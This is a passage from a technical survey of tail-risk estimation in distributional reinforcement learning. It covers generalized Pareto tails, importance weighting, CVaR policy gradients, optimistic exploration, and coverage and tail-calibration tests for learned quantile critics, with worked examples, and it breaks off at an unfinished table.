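Out of 1,000 returns, about 50 fall below the threshold, and all 50 contribute to the estimate at level 0.001. Without the curve, that estimate would be the lowest return. But the fitted estimate also depends on the shape ξ, which 50 excesses are too few to estimate precisely. If the true ξ is 0.25, the standard error of its usual estimate is about 0.18, so 50 excesses are hardly enough to distinguish the three rows of the table. The quantile at 0.01 is similar in all three rows, but the quantile at 0.001 more than doubles in size from the first to the last, so at that level the estimate depends mostly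 on the assumed shape.

Choosing the threshold involves a similar compromise, because the GPD describes the excesses poorly if the threshold is too close to the middle of the distribution, and few excesses remain to fit if it is too far out.

### How the fitted tail enters the Bellman target

Somavaji NS and colleagues build a GPD into an actor-critic agent called EVAC. In such an agent, one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their returns, in this case as quantiles. Their formulas use negated rewards, but in terms of returns an update works like this:

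1. For the next state and action, take the critic's quantile at level 0.04 as the threshold.
2. With probability 0.96, draw a value from the critic's quantiles above the threshold. Otherwise, draw an excess from the GPD and subtract it from the threshold.
3. Multiply the result by γ, add the reward, and use this as the target in the quantile loss.
4. Refit ξ and σ by maximum likelihood to the critic's own quantiles below the threshold. (Both depend on the state and action.)

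Step 4 is the weak point. The GPD smooths and extends the tail that the critic has already learned, but it isn't fitted directly to the observed returns, so it leaves out any disaster that is missing from the critic's estimates.

In the main experiments, simulated robots have a 5% chance of a penalty of 30 or 50 at each step on which they exceed a speed or tilt limit. The table shows how often they exceeded the limit, averaged over five trained agents per method. The three comparison agents also optimize CVaR but learn the tail by quantile regression alone.

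| Robot | EVAC | Best of the three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 14.8% |

The improvement is large, although on Walker2d EVAC collected a reward of only 173, compared with 588 for the highest-scoring competing method. But these penalties are not rare. An agent that spends 100 steps over the limit has only a 0.6 per cent chance of avoiding every penalty. The experiments therefore show that a fitted tail can help an agent that has received the penalty many times, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps one that has received it once or never.

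Somavaji NS and colleagues also compare the critics' predictions with observed returns from a fixed starting state. On Hopper, the average gap between the predicted and observed quantile functions was 0.6 for EVAC and 28.8 for the best competing method. On HalfCheetah, the gaps were 14.9 and 37.6. However, each critic predicted the returns of its own agent, and a robot that stays under the limit has more predictable returns. Evaluating every critic on the same policy would show how much of the improvement comes from the tail model.

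The theoretical argument that fitting a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) lowers variance is weaker than it looks. For the quantile at level 0.02, with the threshold at 0.04, the formulas imply a variance 49 times smaller with the GPD. But they compare equal numbers of returns and excesses, and only one return in 25 is an excess. Correcting for this reduces the factor to about 2, without counting any error in the threshold. An agent can draw unlimited excesses from a fitted GPD, but the calculation omits the errors in the fitted shape ξ and scale σ, which then matter.

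### When the threshold is poor

Moving EVAC's threshold on HalfCheetah from level 0.04 to level 0.10 raised the share of time the agent spent over the limit from 2.9 to 35 per cent. Yet the predicted CVaR(0.05), which the paper defines as an average of the critic's own quantiles, improved from 157 to 184. A designer therefore can't use it to choose the threshold.

Threshold choice also affects Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues (2024), in *EX-DRL*, who add a GPD to an agent that hedges options at a simulated bank. Client orders arrive at random over 30 days. Each day, the agent decides how much to pay to reduce the portfolio's exposure to large moves in the stock price. The threshold is the quantile at level 0.05, and a separate network outputs ξ and σ. These are the results with an annual volatility of 0.5, from 5,000 test scenarios:

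| Objective in training | Measured on test scenarios | Quantile regression alone | With GPD tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile at 0.05 | Quantile at 0.05 | −9.86 | −9.51 |
| CVaR(0.05) | Quantile at 0.05 | −10.66 | −9.68 |
| Quantile at 0.01 | Quantile at 0.01 | −14.47 | −12.66 |
| CVaR(0.01) | Quantile at 0.01 | −14.58 | −13.00 |

At level 0.01, losses fell by 11 to 12 per cent, and the mean result improved in three of the four cases. But at volatilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the agent without the GPD did slightly better. Malekzadeh and colleagues attribute this to using the same threshold level for every volatility. They had chosen that level from four candidates by performance on several test scenarios. A trading desk can't tune the threshold to next month's volatility if it doesn't know what that volatility will be.

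They also restrict ξ to values between 0 and 1, which keeps CVaR finite but rules out any tail lighter than exponential. The simulated stock price has no jumps, and its extremes correspond to ξ = 0, the lower limit of the permitted range. The restriction therefore makes the fitted tail of losses somewhat too heavy, which errs on the side of caution in this simulation.

The training loss may introduce a larger error. The printed formula averages the loss separately over samples from the tail and samples from the rest, then adds the two averages. This gives the worst 5 per cent of outcomes half the weight, so the estimate labelled as the 0.05 quantile converges to the true 0.005 quantile. If the code follows the formula, some of the agent's extra caution comes from this shift rather than from a better model of the tail.

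### When the data contain no extreme

A fitted tail extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes to worse ones. This is reasonable if the same process produces both, as when a stock that often falls 3 per cent in a day occasionally falls 8 per cent. It fails when a disaster has a separate cause. For example, a delivery robot's ordinary delays contain no information about how often its battery catches fire, so a GPD fitted to them will predict only longer delays.

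The fit can also fail when the disaster is in the data. In the previous section's example, the disaster has a 0.1 per cent chance per step, but all the values stored by a QR-DQN agent with 200 quantiles become 0 and do not reflect it. An EVAC-style fit to those values finds excesses of exactly 0, so it cannot recover the tail by extrapolation.

A designer who knows such a disaster is possible can simulate it to include it in the data, or add its probability and severity to the target by hand. Both methods require a rough estimate of the probability, but even that is better than the zero the agent would otherwise learn.

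### Oversampling and its bias

If disasters are rare in the agent's replay buffer (its stored transitions), one remedy is to sample them more often for training. Without a correction, this changes the quantiles the agent learns.

Take one action in one state, and let a quarter of each batch come from its worst 10 per cent of outcomes and the rest from all its outcomes. An event with a true probability of 1 per cent that belongs to the worst tenth now makes up

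0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 10% = 3.25%

of the batch. The quantile loss finds the quantiles of whatever data it receives, so the agent learns that the event happens 3.25 per cent of the time. An agent meant to optimize CVaR(0.1) ends up optimizing roughly CVaR(0.03), because the worst 3.1 per cent of real outcomes now fill a tenth of the batch.

Bellman updates compound the error. In the 100-step example, a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster per step would become 0.325 per cent, and the chance over the whole episode would rise from 9.5 to 28 per cent, given enough quantiles to represent it.

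Importance weights correct this by multiplying each sample's loss by its true probability divided by its probability of selection. Here, the worst tenth of outcomes get a weight of 1/3.25, or 0.31, and the others get 1/0.75, or 1.33. The event's weighted share is 3.25 per cent × 0.31, which is 1 per cent again, and the estimates return to the true quantiles.

The bias arises only when the selection depends on how an action turned out. A designer can train more often on the wet patch of floor without reweighting the samples, as long as whether the robot slipped doesn't affect which samples are chosen. In a table of estimates, the patch just gets more updates, while in a neural network it also gets more influence on the fit, which may be what a cautious agent needs.

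Resampling stored transitions speeds up learning but adds no information. If the buffer holds five accidents, drawing each one a thousand times still gives the agent only five to learn from, whereas a simulator can produce new ones.

### Harder episodes and the CVaR learner that ignores success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, generate new episodes under harder conditions. They start from CVaR policy gradient, which runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the policy using only the worst fraction α of them. At α = 0.05, it discards 95 per cent of its data, including every success.

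This can stop learning altogether. In their maze, the agent gains 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, up to a total of 32. The short route passes a spot where a guard stands in 20 per cent of episodes and takes a random number of points, with a mean of 32. The average loss from passing the spot is 6.4 points over all episodes, but about 76 over the worst 5 per cent. The long route avoids the guard and has the best CVaR(0.05).

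During training with the standard method, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these episodes were never among the worst 5 per cent, so they didn't affect the policy. In most batches, none of the worst episodes reached the guard or the goal, and all of them returned exactly −32. The update weights each of these episodes by the gap between its return and the α-quantile, which was 0 for all of them, so the policy stopped changing. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

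Larger batches don't help a policy escape when a fraction β of its returns are tied at the lowest value and β is greater than α. The probability of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most n·e^(−2N(β−α)²). With a quarter of returns tied, α = 0.05 and 400 episodes per update, the chance of escaping in a million updates is below one in ten million.

The CeSoR algorithm combines two changes. It starts training at α = 1, which uses every episode, and lowers α to its target over the first 80 per cent of training. It also learns which conditions lead to bad returns and samples them more often, using importance weights to correct for this. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution of conditions, in case the dangerous ones change as the policy improves.

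In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when training combined the harder conditions with the gradual schedule. With the harder conditions alone, it still did not learn from its successes, and with the schedule alone, it learned the short route. In a driving game where the car ahead brakes hard at 0.2 per cent of its decisions, CeSoR reduced the CVaR(0.01) cost by 28 per cent and avoided the rare collisions that a risk-neutral agent had. The standard CVaR method did worse on CVaR than the risk-neutral agent.

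The designer has to control the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but harder on a road. The correction is also incomplete, because the experiments clip the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for stability. If the sampler makes a condition 20 times more common, its weight should be 0.05 but is clipped to 0.2, so the condition counts four times as much as it should. This makes training more cautious, but it no longer optimizes the stated α.

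CeSoR works only with policy gradients, but Greenberg and colleagues report similar limitations in distributional agents. A quantile agent learns from its successes, since every return enters its loss, but its policy can still stop improving. As long as the current policy fails in more than 5 per cent of episodes whichever action the agent takes next, every action has a CVaR(0.05) of −32, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Starting with a mild distortion and gradually strengthening it should help too.

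### Optimism for a cautious agent

Harder conditions don't improve the estimates for actions that the agent won't try, such as using the loading ramp, which the warehouse robot avoids because it overestimates the danger.

*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) has the agent explore using an optimistic estimate of CVaR. If the agent has tried an action n times, the method lowers the cumulative distribution function of that action's return by c/√n, where c is a constant, but never below zero. This moves probability from the worst outcomes to the highest possible return.

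Suppose an action has returned 0 in 20 of 100 tries and 10 in the rest, and no return can exceed 20. Its estimated CVaR(0.25) is 2. With c = 1, the shift is 0.1, so the probability of 0 falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the optimistic CVaR(0.25) is 6. After 10,000 tries with the same proportions, the optimistic CVaR(0.25) is 2.4. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more, even if the returns vary widely.

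Keramati and colleagues implement this in a version of C51, but the rule is also easy to apply in IQN. Lowering the distribution function by c/√n is the same as reading the quantile at level τ + c/√n instead of τ, and using the highest possible return when the sum exceeds 1. Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and a large enough c, the estimate is at least the true CVaR with high probability, at every level α simultaneously. In large state spaces, where exact counts are useless, a second model estimates how familiar each state and action is.

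The optimistic agent learned a good CVaR(0.25) policy faster than one that explores by occasional random actions, in simulations of machine replacement, HIV treatment and insulin dosing. It also learned faster than IQN with random exploration on the HIV task. For insulin, Keramati and colleagues tuned the settings on one simulated patient and tested them on three others. The table shows the share of episodes during training with dangerously high or low blood sugar:

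| Patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Optimism reduced the harm here because the agent found a safe policy sooner, but this depends on the agent being able to survive its mistakes. With c = 1, the optimistic estimate leaves out a disaster with a 1 per cent probability until the agent has tried the action 10,000 times, by which point it should have suffered about 100 disasters. Keramati and colleagues therefore recommend the method for outcomes that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

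### Ensembles as a measure of ignorance

An agent can also estimate its ignorance without counting, by training several critics on the same data from different random initial weights. The critics' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and depend more on the initial weights where data are scarce. The spread of quantiles within one critic describes randomness in the outcome, and the spread between critics at the same quantile level describes ignorance.

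Here are five invented estimates of a high cost quantile for two of the warehouse robot's options.

| Option | Five critics | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Ramp | 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 | 10 | 6.4 |

To explore, the robot can subtract the standard deviation from the mean, which gives 9.4 for the wet floor and 3.6 for the ramp, so it tries the ramp. After training, if the robot has to be careful, it can add the standard deviation instead, which gives 10.6 and 16.4, so it crosses the wet floor.

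*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses the optimistic version in an agent called ORAC, which maximizes reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost below a limit. When exploring, ORAC shifts its actions towards those with a high optimistic estimate of reward and a low optimistic estimate of the cost's CVaR. It puts more weight on the cost when even the optimistic estimate of its CVaR exceeds the limit. The shift shrinks to zero during training.

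McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC on a version of the guarded maze in which the short route costs 2 without the guard and 20 with him. The long route always costs 4, and the limit on CVaR(0.05) is 5. The baseline is WCSAC, the same kind of agent without optimistic exploration. With the guard present in 15 per cent of episodes, WCSAC found the long route in six of ten training runs and ORAC in all ten. At 10 per cent, WCSAC found it in three runs and ORAC in eight. For both agents, they added a small reward along the long route because agents in early tests got stuck there.

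The gains were smaller on harder tasks. In a navigation task with moving obstacles, where the limit on the CVaR of cost was 10, ORAC reduced CVaR(0.5) from 11.9 to 9.6. In agents trained for CVaR(0.25), that measure was higher with ORAC (12.7 against 11.4), and both agents exceeded the limit. The standard deviations across runs were between 2.8 and 4.7, so these differences are hard to interpret. In a building simulation with random power cuts, ORAC earned a higher reward than WCSAC (−1,299 against −1,418) with almost the same CVaR(0.05) cost, and both stayed within the limit.

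ORAC doesn't guarantee safety during training. All the critics in an ensemble can also be wrong together, since they share data and an architecture. If the agent tries an action fifty times without an accident, all five critics may rate it as safe. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of safety, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

### Tail penalties in language-model training

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's loss instead of its data. The method is for language-model post-training, in which reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a reward for each answer it generates. The critic predicts 200 quantiles of the value distribution after each token (a word or piece of a word). The rewards come from another model or from a majority vote over several answers, so many of them are wrong.

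The DVPO loss adds seven terms to quantile regression. One penalises the critic only when its lower tail is wider than the target's, while for the upper tail the penalty applies only when the critic's is narrower. Zhu and colleagues intend this to suppress noise in the low rewards while keeping information about the high ones.

Any change that both penalties make to the critic's estimated distribution pushes it towards a narrower lower tail and a wider upper tail than the data support. This makes sense when a very low value probably reflects a faulty label. For a driving agent, however, a very low return may be a real crash, and either penalty would hide the outcome that is most important to estimate.

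Another term penalises the squared difference between the predicted and target averages over the lowest tenth of quantiles, or CVaR(0.1). This can miscalibrate the tail because it compares them one sample at a time, and the average of CVaRs is generally not the CVaR of the combined distribution. Consider a next state worth exactly −100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Each sampled target has a CVaR(0.1) of −100 or 0, and these average −1. The true CVaR(0.1) is −10, so this term pulls the critic towards a tail that is far too mild.

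Training on science questions with DVPO raised average accuracy over seven science and mathematics tests from 34.6 to 39.6 per cent. The best competing method reached 37.7 per cent, and DVPO without the tail control reached 36.4 per cent. About half of the drop from removing the tail control comes from AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, where accuracy fell from 56.7 to 45.0 per cent.

We can't tell from these scores whether the lower tail became more accurate. The policy learns from the mean of the predicted distribution, so it doesn't use the tail directly. The evidence supports using DVPO to train on noisy rewards, but it gives no reason to adopt DVPO's penalties for estimating rare disasters.

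DVPO's critic has three sets of quantile outputs, and one term in the loss penalises any difference between them. This steadies the average prediction, but it also reduces the disagreement that could show where the critic lacks data.

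## Testing the learned quantiles against observed returns

If a critic estimates the 0.05 quantile of the return as −10, about one episode in twenty should return −10 or less. A designer can check this by running the agent and counting those episodes. The share of observed returns at or below a predicted quantile is the quantile's coverage, which should equal the quantile's level, here 0.05.

### The coverage test

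1. Freeze the policy and the critic. Turn off random exploration, unless the finished agent will also explore.
2. Choose start states that resemble the situations the agent will meet in use.
3. In each start state, record the action the policy takes and the critic's quantiles for that action.
4. Run a fresh episode from there and compute its discounted return, with the same γ and the same units of reward as in training.
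5. For each level, divide the number of returns at or below the predicted quantile by the number of episodes, and compare the result with the level.

Stored episodes from training won't do, because earlier versions of the policy produced them and the critic has already learned from them.

The test requires the critic to describe the policy that the agent runs. If the agent applies the distortion only when choosing actions, the critic can fail even if its quantiles are exact for the policy it learned. In Lim and Malik's two-step problem, such a critic's 0.25 quantile is 1, but the agent gets less than 1 in 40 per cent of episodes. The test doesn't apply to a critic trained for a dynamic objective, because its quantiles don't describe the return.

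When returns take only a few values, the share of returns at or below a correct quantile can be far above the quantile's level. Suppose the return is −100 with probability 0.095 and otherwise 0. The true quantile at level 0.2 is 0, yet every return is at or below 0. The designer should therefore also compute the share of returns strictly below the quantile, which is about 0.095 here. If the quantile is right, its level lies between the two shares, apart from sampling noise.

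With this second count, the test can detect the disaster that QR-DQN's 200 quantiles missed in the earlier example. All the predicted quantiles are 0, including the lowest, at level 0.0025. In 400 episodes, about 38 returns would fall strictly below that lowest quantile, compared with at most about one if it were correct.

If an episode has no natural end, the designer has to cut it off. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, stopping after 1,000 steps leaves out at most about 0.004 of the return, but stopping after 100 steps can leave out about 37.

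### How many episodes the test needs

If the learned 5 per cent quantile is correct, 400 episodes should give about 20 returns at or below it, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so any count from 12 to 28 is unremarkable. A quantile with a true coverage of 10 per cent would give about 40, well outside that range.

Lower levels need more episodes. Distinguishing a coverage of 2 per cent from the correct 1 per cent takes about 1,000 episodes, which give on average 20 returns below the quantile instead of 10. If the designer rejects the quantile when 16 or more returns fall below it, the test wrongly rejects a correct quantile about 5 per cent of the time and detects the doubled rate about 85 per cent of the time. With 400 episodes and the same rate of false alarms, it detects the doubled rate only about 55 per cent of the time. At level 0.001, even 1,000 episodes have a 37 per cent chance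 of containing no return below a correct quantile, so the designer can learn very little from a count of zero.

Using every state in an episode as a start state gives more returns, but those returns share most of their rewards. If a robot has an accident at step 90, the returns from all the earlier steps include it. For example, 40 episodes of 100 states each give 4,000 returns, of which 200 should fall below their 0.05 quantiles. The standard deviation of that count would be 14 if the returns were independent, and 138 if all the returns in an episode fell below their quantiles together or not at all. The designer can use one state per episode, or use them all and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes.

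### Reading the counts

These are invented results for four critics, with the share of returns at or below three predicted quantiles:

| Level 0.05 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.95 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 50% | 88% | Predicted distribution too narrow |
| 1% | 50% | 99% | Predicted distribution too wide |
| 12% | 68% | 98% | All predictions too high |
| 12% | 50% | 95% | Only the lower tail too optimistic |

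If too many returns fall below a low quantile, the estimate is too high, which is the dangerous error for a cautious agent. A coarse quantile grid, a large Huber threshold, or picking the highest of several noisy estimates can cause this. If too few returns fall below the quantile, the estimate is too low. This can happen if the designer oversampled bad outcomes without importance weights, or if the tail estimates still reflect an older, worse policy.

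The designer should check each quantile level separately. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) warn in *t0*, a report on a time-series forecasting model, that the band between two quantiles can have the right coverage while both quantiles are off in the same direction. For example, if 8 per cent of returns fall below the 0.05 quantile and 2 per cent fall above the 0.95 quantile, both quantiles are too high, but the band still contains the correct 90 per cent.

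### Correct overall but wrong by state

Suppose the warehouse robot starts 200 episodes by the wet floor and 200 by the loading ramp. Two returns fall below the critic's 0.05 quantile at the wet floor and 18 at the ramp. The total of 20 is the expected 5% of 400, but each group should have about 10, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The critic's quantile is too low at the wet floor and too high at the ramp, so a robot that can choose between them will use the ramp too often.

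*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the agent's ignorance also affects the spread of the learned quantiles in unfamiliar states, so these states are the first place to look for such errors. A designer can group the start states by how often the agent visited similar ones in training, or by the action the policy chooses. The groups must depend only on what is known at the start of the episode, because a group chosen for its bad outcomes will fail the test even if the critic is perfect. With 20 groups, one will typically fall outside its 95 per cent range by chance, so any group that fails is worth retesting.

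A critic can pass the overall test and still be useless. If it predicts the same distribution in every state, that of returns pooled over all start states, its coverage is correct at every level, but it gives the agent no information about the current state. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about forecasts that ignore the recent past. One safeguard is to compute the average quantile loss on the test episodes, which should be clearly lower for the critic than for this constant prediction.

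### How bad the returns below the quantile are

Correct coverage at level 0.05 doesn't validate a prediction of CVaR(0.05), because coverage measures how often returns fall below the predicted quantile, not how far below. If the predicted 0.05 quantile is −10 and 5 per cent of returns fall below it, the test gives the same result whether those returns average −12 or −200, even though that average is the CVaR(0.05).

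Weather forecasters have a test for this. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, build on a definition of tail calibration by Allen and colleagues. They state it for unusually high outcomes such as strong winds. For low returns, let F be the predicted cumulative distribution function and t a threshold in the lower tail. The predictions are tail calibrated at t if they meet two conditions:

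- The probability that the return Z falls below t equals the average of F(t) over the predictions.
- Among the returns below t, the ratio F(Z)/F(t) is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The first condition concerns how often bad returns happen, and the second concerns how bad they are. If a return has a ratio of 0.1, the prediction implies that only a tenth of the returns below t should be at least as bad. Too many ratios near 0 therefore show that the real tail is worse than predicted.

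Wessel and colleagues use one threshold for all forecasts. For an agent whose returns differ greatly between states, it may be more practical to use each state's own predicted 0.05 quantile as the threshold. The first condition is then the same as the coverage test.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 returns fall below their predicted 0.05 quantiles, exactly as they should. The critic's own tail divides these returns into four bands, each of which should contain about 12.5:

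| F(Z)/F(t) | Expected returns | Observed returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 (mildest) | 12.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 12.5 | 7 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 12.5 | 11 |
| 0 to 0.25 (worst) | 12.5 | 27 |

The worst band contains more than twice its expected share of returns, an excess of nearly five standard deviations. This critic estimates the frequency of bad returns correctly but greatly underestimates their severity. With 400 episodes, each band would contain only about five returns, so testing severity takes more episodes than testing coverage at the same level.

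Neither ordinary calibration nor tail calibration implies the other. In a study of UK wind speeds, Wessel and colleagues tried simple parametric models, neural networks that output the parameters of a distribution, and generative models. None of them, including the more flexible ones, was tail calibrated for extreme winds. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss improved the forecasts of extremes but worsened the forecasts of ordinary weather.

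They also note that training on a standard forecasting score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), tends to give narrower distributions than maximum likelihood when the model can't represent the true distribution exactly. This may matter for IQN, because the plain quantile loss averaged over all levels is half the CRPS. Although the result concerns wind speeds rather than returns, it is a reason to test the tail predicted by a large network as carefully as that predicted by a small one.

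### Levels below the trained range

A program may return a number for a quantile level that the model never learned. The clearest measurements of this problem come from forecasting, so they are only an analogy for reinforcement learning. The model of Meyer and colleagues learns quantiles at five levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. When a user asked for the 0.01 quantile, the released software returned the 0.1 quantile. Over 97 forecasting tasks, 10.9 per cent of outcomes fell below this supposed 0.01 quantile.

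Meyer and colleagues then extended the tail with an exponential curve through the two lowest learned quantiles, q₁ and q₂ at levels τ₁ and τ₂:

F⁻¹(τ) = q₁ − (q₂ − q₁) × ln(τ₁/τ) / ln(τ₂/τ₁)

A generalised Pareto tail with shape ξ = 0, fitted through quantiles of 2 at level 0.1 and 7 at level 0.25, gives −10.6 at level 0.01. Extrapolating in this way brought the coverage of the 0.01 quantile down to 1.6 per cent without retraining. The estimate will still be too optimistic if the true tail is heavier.

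A QR-DQN agent with 200 quantiles has the same limit at level 0.0025, the lowest level it learns. If a program returns the lowest stored value for level 0.001, 2.5 times as many returns as expected will fall below it, even with a perfect critic. The problem is harder to notice with IQN because its network outputs a value for any level, including the lowest ones, on which it has hardly trained.

Training on extreme levels helps, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy at other levels. Chronos-2 is a forecasting model that learns the 0.01 quantile directly. On a set of 12 tasks, 0.9 per cent of outcomes fell below its 0.01 quantile, and 15.8 per cent fell below its 0.1 quantile. A CVaR(0.1) agent uses all the levels up to 0.1, so its designer should test several of them.

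### Published tests of quantile critics

Few studies have tested the coverage of QR-DQN or IQN critics directly. The closest is *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which tested QTD, the fixed-policy version of QR-DQN's update. It used a table of 20 quantiles per state for a two-state task and a neural network with 30 quantiles for a task with a continuous state. On both tasks, fewer than 90 per cent of returns fell inside the critic's 90 per cent intervals.

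The shortfall in the two-state task is larger than it looks. The paper's formula uses the lowest and highest of the 20 quantiles, at levels 0.025 and 0.975, as the ends of the interval, so exact quantiles would have covered 95 per cent of returns. But the result doesn't show how much of the error was in the lower tail, and neither task involved an agent that improves its policy as it learns.

Gan and colleagues correct the intervals with conformal prediction, which sets the margin of error from a model's mistakes on held-out data. Their data contain only 30 steps of each episode, so they add up k observed rewards and complete the return with a random draw from the critic's distribution k steps later. They measure how far each completed return lies from the critic's mean and choose a margin at least as large as 90 per cent of these distances. The new intervals covered close to 90 per cent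 of returns for every k from 1 to 5.

This repair is of limited use to a cautious agent. The interval has the same width in every state, so it can still be too narrow in some states and too wide in others. It is also symmetric around the mean, which discards the shape of the learned tail. The guarantee also assumes that the return has a bounded density, which rules out a return that is either 0 or −100.

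If fresh episodes are available, a designer can use a simpler method to correct a single quantile. For level 0.05, the designer runs 399 episodes and computes how far each return falls short of its predicted quantile, counting returns above the quantile as negative shortfalls. Lowering every predicted quantile by the 20th-largest shortfall ensures that a new return from the same mix of start states has at most a 5 per cent probability of falling below its corrected quantile. However, subtracting the same amount from every action's estimate doesn't change which action scores highest, so the agent remains exactly as cautious as before. Corrections that differ between actions could change the policy, and the critic would then need to be retrained and tested again.

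Collecting fresh episodes can be too dangerous, for instance when the policy treats patients. Gan and colleagues also handle data recorded under a different policy, by applying importance weights to the recorded sequences. If the new policy takes each recorded action with probability 0.9 and the old one with 0.5, the weight is about 19 after five steps and about 10²⁵ after 100. Using only k steps keeps the weights manageable. But their tests changed the policy only slightly. In the two-state task, for example, the probability of leaving the first state rose from 0.4 to 0.5.

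*Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) instead builds calibration into training by adding a conformal term to a quantile agent's loss. It warns that the usual coverage guarantee may not hold in reinforcement learning, because the guarantee assumes the data come from sufficiently similar distributions. *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set how pessimistic an agent should be when learning from a fixed dataset, and still describes this use of the method as "underexplored".

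### Confidence intervals for a learned distribution

For small problems with a table of states, a designer can also estimate how far the learned distribution might move with a different sample of data. Cheng, Peng and Zhang give a confidence interval for the average of any smooth function of the return:

estimate ± 1.96 σ̂/√n

Here n is the number of samples for each state and action. The standard error σ̂/√n combines the noise in the sampled rewards and transitions with the sensitivity of the quantiles to that noise. To compute it, the designer must also estimate the reward density.

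They tested the interval on a problem with two states, one action and γ = 0.9, repeating the experiment 1,000 times for each setting. These are the shares of 95 per cent intervals that contained the correct value:

| Quantiles | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85.9% | 94.0% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50 | 83.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 85.4% | 93.4% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

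A hundred samples per state were enough in this test, far fewer than Cheng, Peng and Zhang's theorem on the normal approximation would require. The function tested was smooth and gave no special weight to the tail. The same approach should give an interval for a distorted expectation with fixed weights, but they did not test that case.

The "correct value" in this table comes from the distribution that the quantile method would learn from unlimited data, which can differ from the true return distribution. If the quantile grid misses a disastrous return, more data will narrow the interval around a value that omits it. The interval therefore can't replace the coverage test, which compares the predictions with returns the agent received.

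## Estimating a trained policy's tail performance

A critic can pass every coverage test even if the policy is bad. To estimate how the policy performs in its worst episodes, the designer can run n complete, independent episodes under the same conditions as in the coverage test and record the return from each, without using the critic. A static objective requires discounted returns, but undiscounted returns are also worth recording if late losses matter as much as early ones.

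### The sorted-return estimator

To estimate a distorted expectation, the designer sorts the n returns from worst to best and weights them like the quantiles on a grid, giving the i-th return the weight h(i/n) − h((i−1)/n). For CVaR(0.1) with 25 episodes, the worst tenth is 2.5 episodes, so the two lowest returns count in full, the third-lowest counts as half, and the total is divided by 2.5.

Tied returns at the quantile can make a CVaR estimate wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 episodes return −100 and the other 95 return 0. The worst ten episodes average −50, which is the correct estimate of CVaR(0.1). Averaging all returns at or below the 0.1 quantile, which is 0, gives −5, the ordinary mean. Averaging only the returns strictly below it gives −100. Averaging everything beyond the quantile is safe when the return has a positive density there, a condition that *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*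 (2019) states.

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which returns of 0, 0.5 and 1 have probabilities 0.04, 0.08 and 0.88. The worst tenth of outcomes includes all of the 0.04 probability at 0 and 0.06 of the 0.08 probability at 0.5, so CVaR(0.1) is 0.06 × 0.5/0.1 = 0.3. The threshold form of CVaR, which needs no special rule for ties, gives the same answer. The threshold is 0.5 and the expected shortfall below it is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, so CVaR(0.1) is 0.5 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.3.

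### Why small samples look too good

The sorted-return estimate of CVaR is too high on average. In the threshold form, CVaR is the highest value over all possible thresholds, and the estimator uses the threshold that gives the highest value on the sample. The sample value at the true best threshold is correct on average, but the estimate is never lower than that value and is usually higher.

For normal returns with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true CVaR(0.1) is −1.75. The average estimate is −1.54 from 10 episodes, −1.64 from 20 and −1.73 from 100. In large samples, the bias is about (1 − α)/(2n f(q)), where f(q) is the density at the α-quantile. Every concave distortion is a mixture of CVaRs, so its estimate is also too high on average, while the estimate for a convex distortion is too low.

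With 100 episodes, the bias of the CVaR(0.1) estimate is small compared with its random error, but averaging several estimates doesn't remove it. Averaging the estimates from 100 batches of ten episodes, for example, leaves the full bias of a ten-episode estimate. Pooling the 1,000 returns before sorting them nearly eliminates that bias.

The bias is much larger for rare disasters. If an episode returns −100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, CVaR(0.01) is −100. An evaluation with 100 episodes gives an estimate of −100 if at least one disaster happens and 0 if none does, so the estimates average −63.

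In finance, standard estimates of a single quantile can also understate risk. In portfolio tests in *Unbiased estimation of risk* (2016), losses exceeded the standard estimates of the 5 per cent quantile more often than they exceeded an unbiased estimate, by up to 29.2 per cent. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) finds that CVaR needs a larger correction than the quantile at the same level.

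### How many episodes to run

For large n, the variance of the CVaR estimate is the variance of the shortfall below the α-quantile, divided by α²n. The table gives n times this variance for returns with a standard deviation of 1 and the number of episodes needed for a standard error of 0.1.

| Measure | Normal returns | Episodes | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
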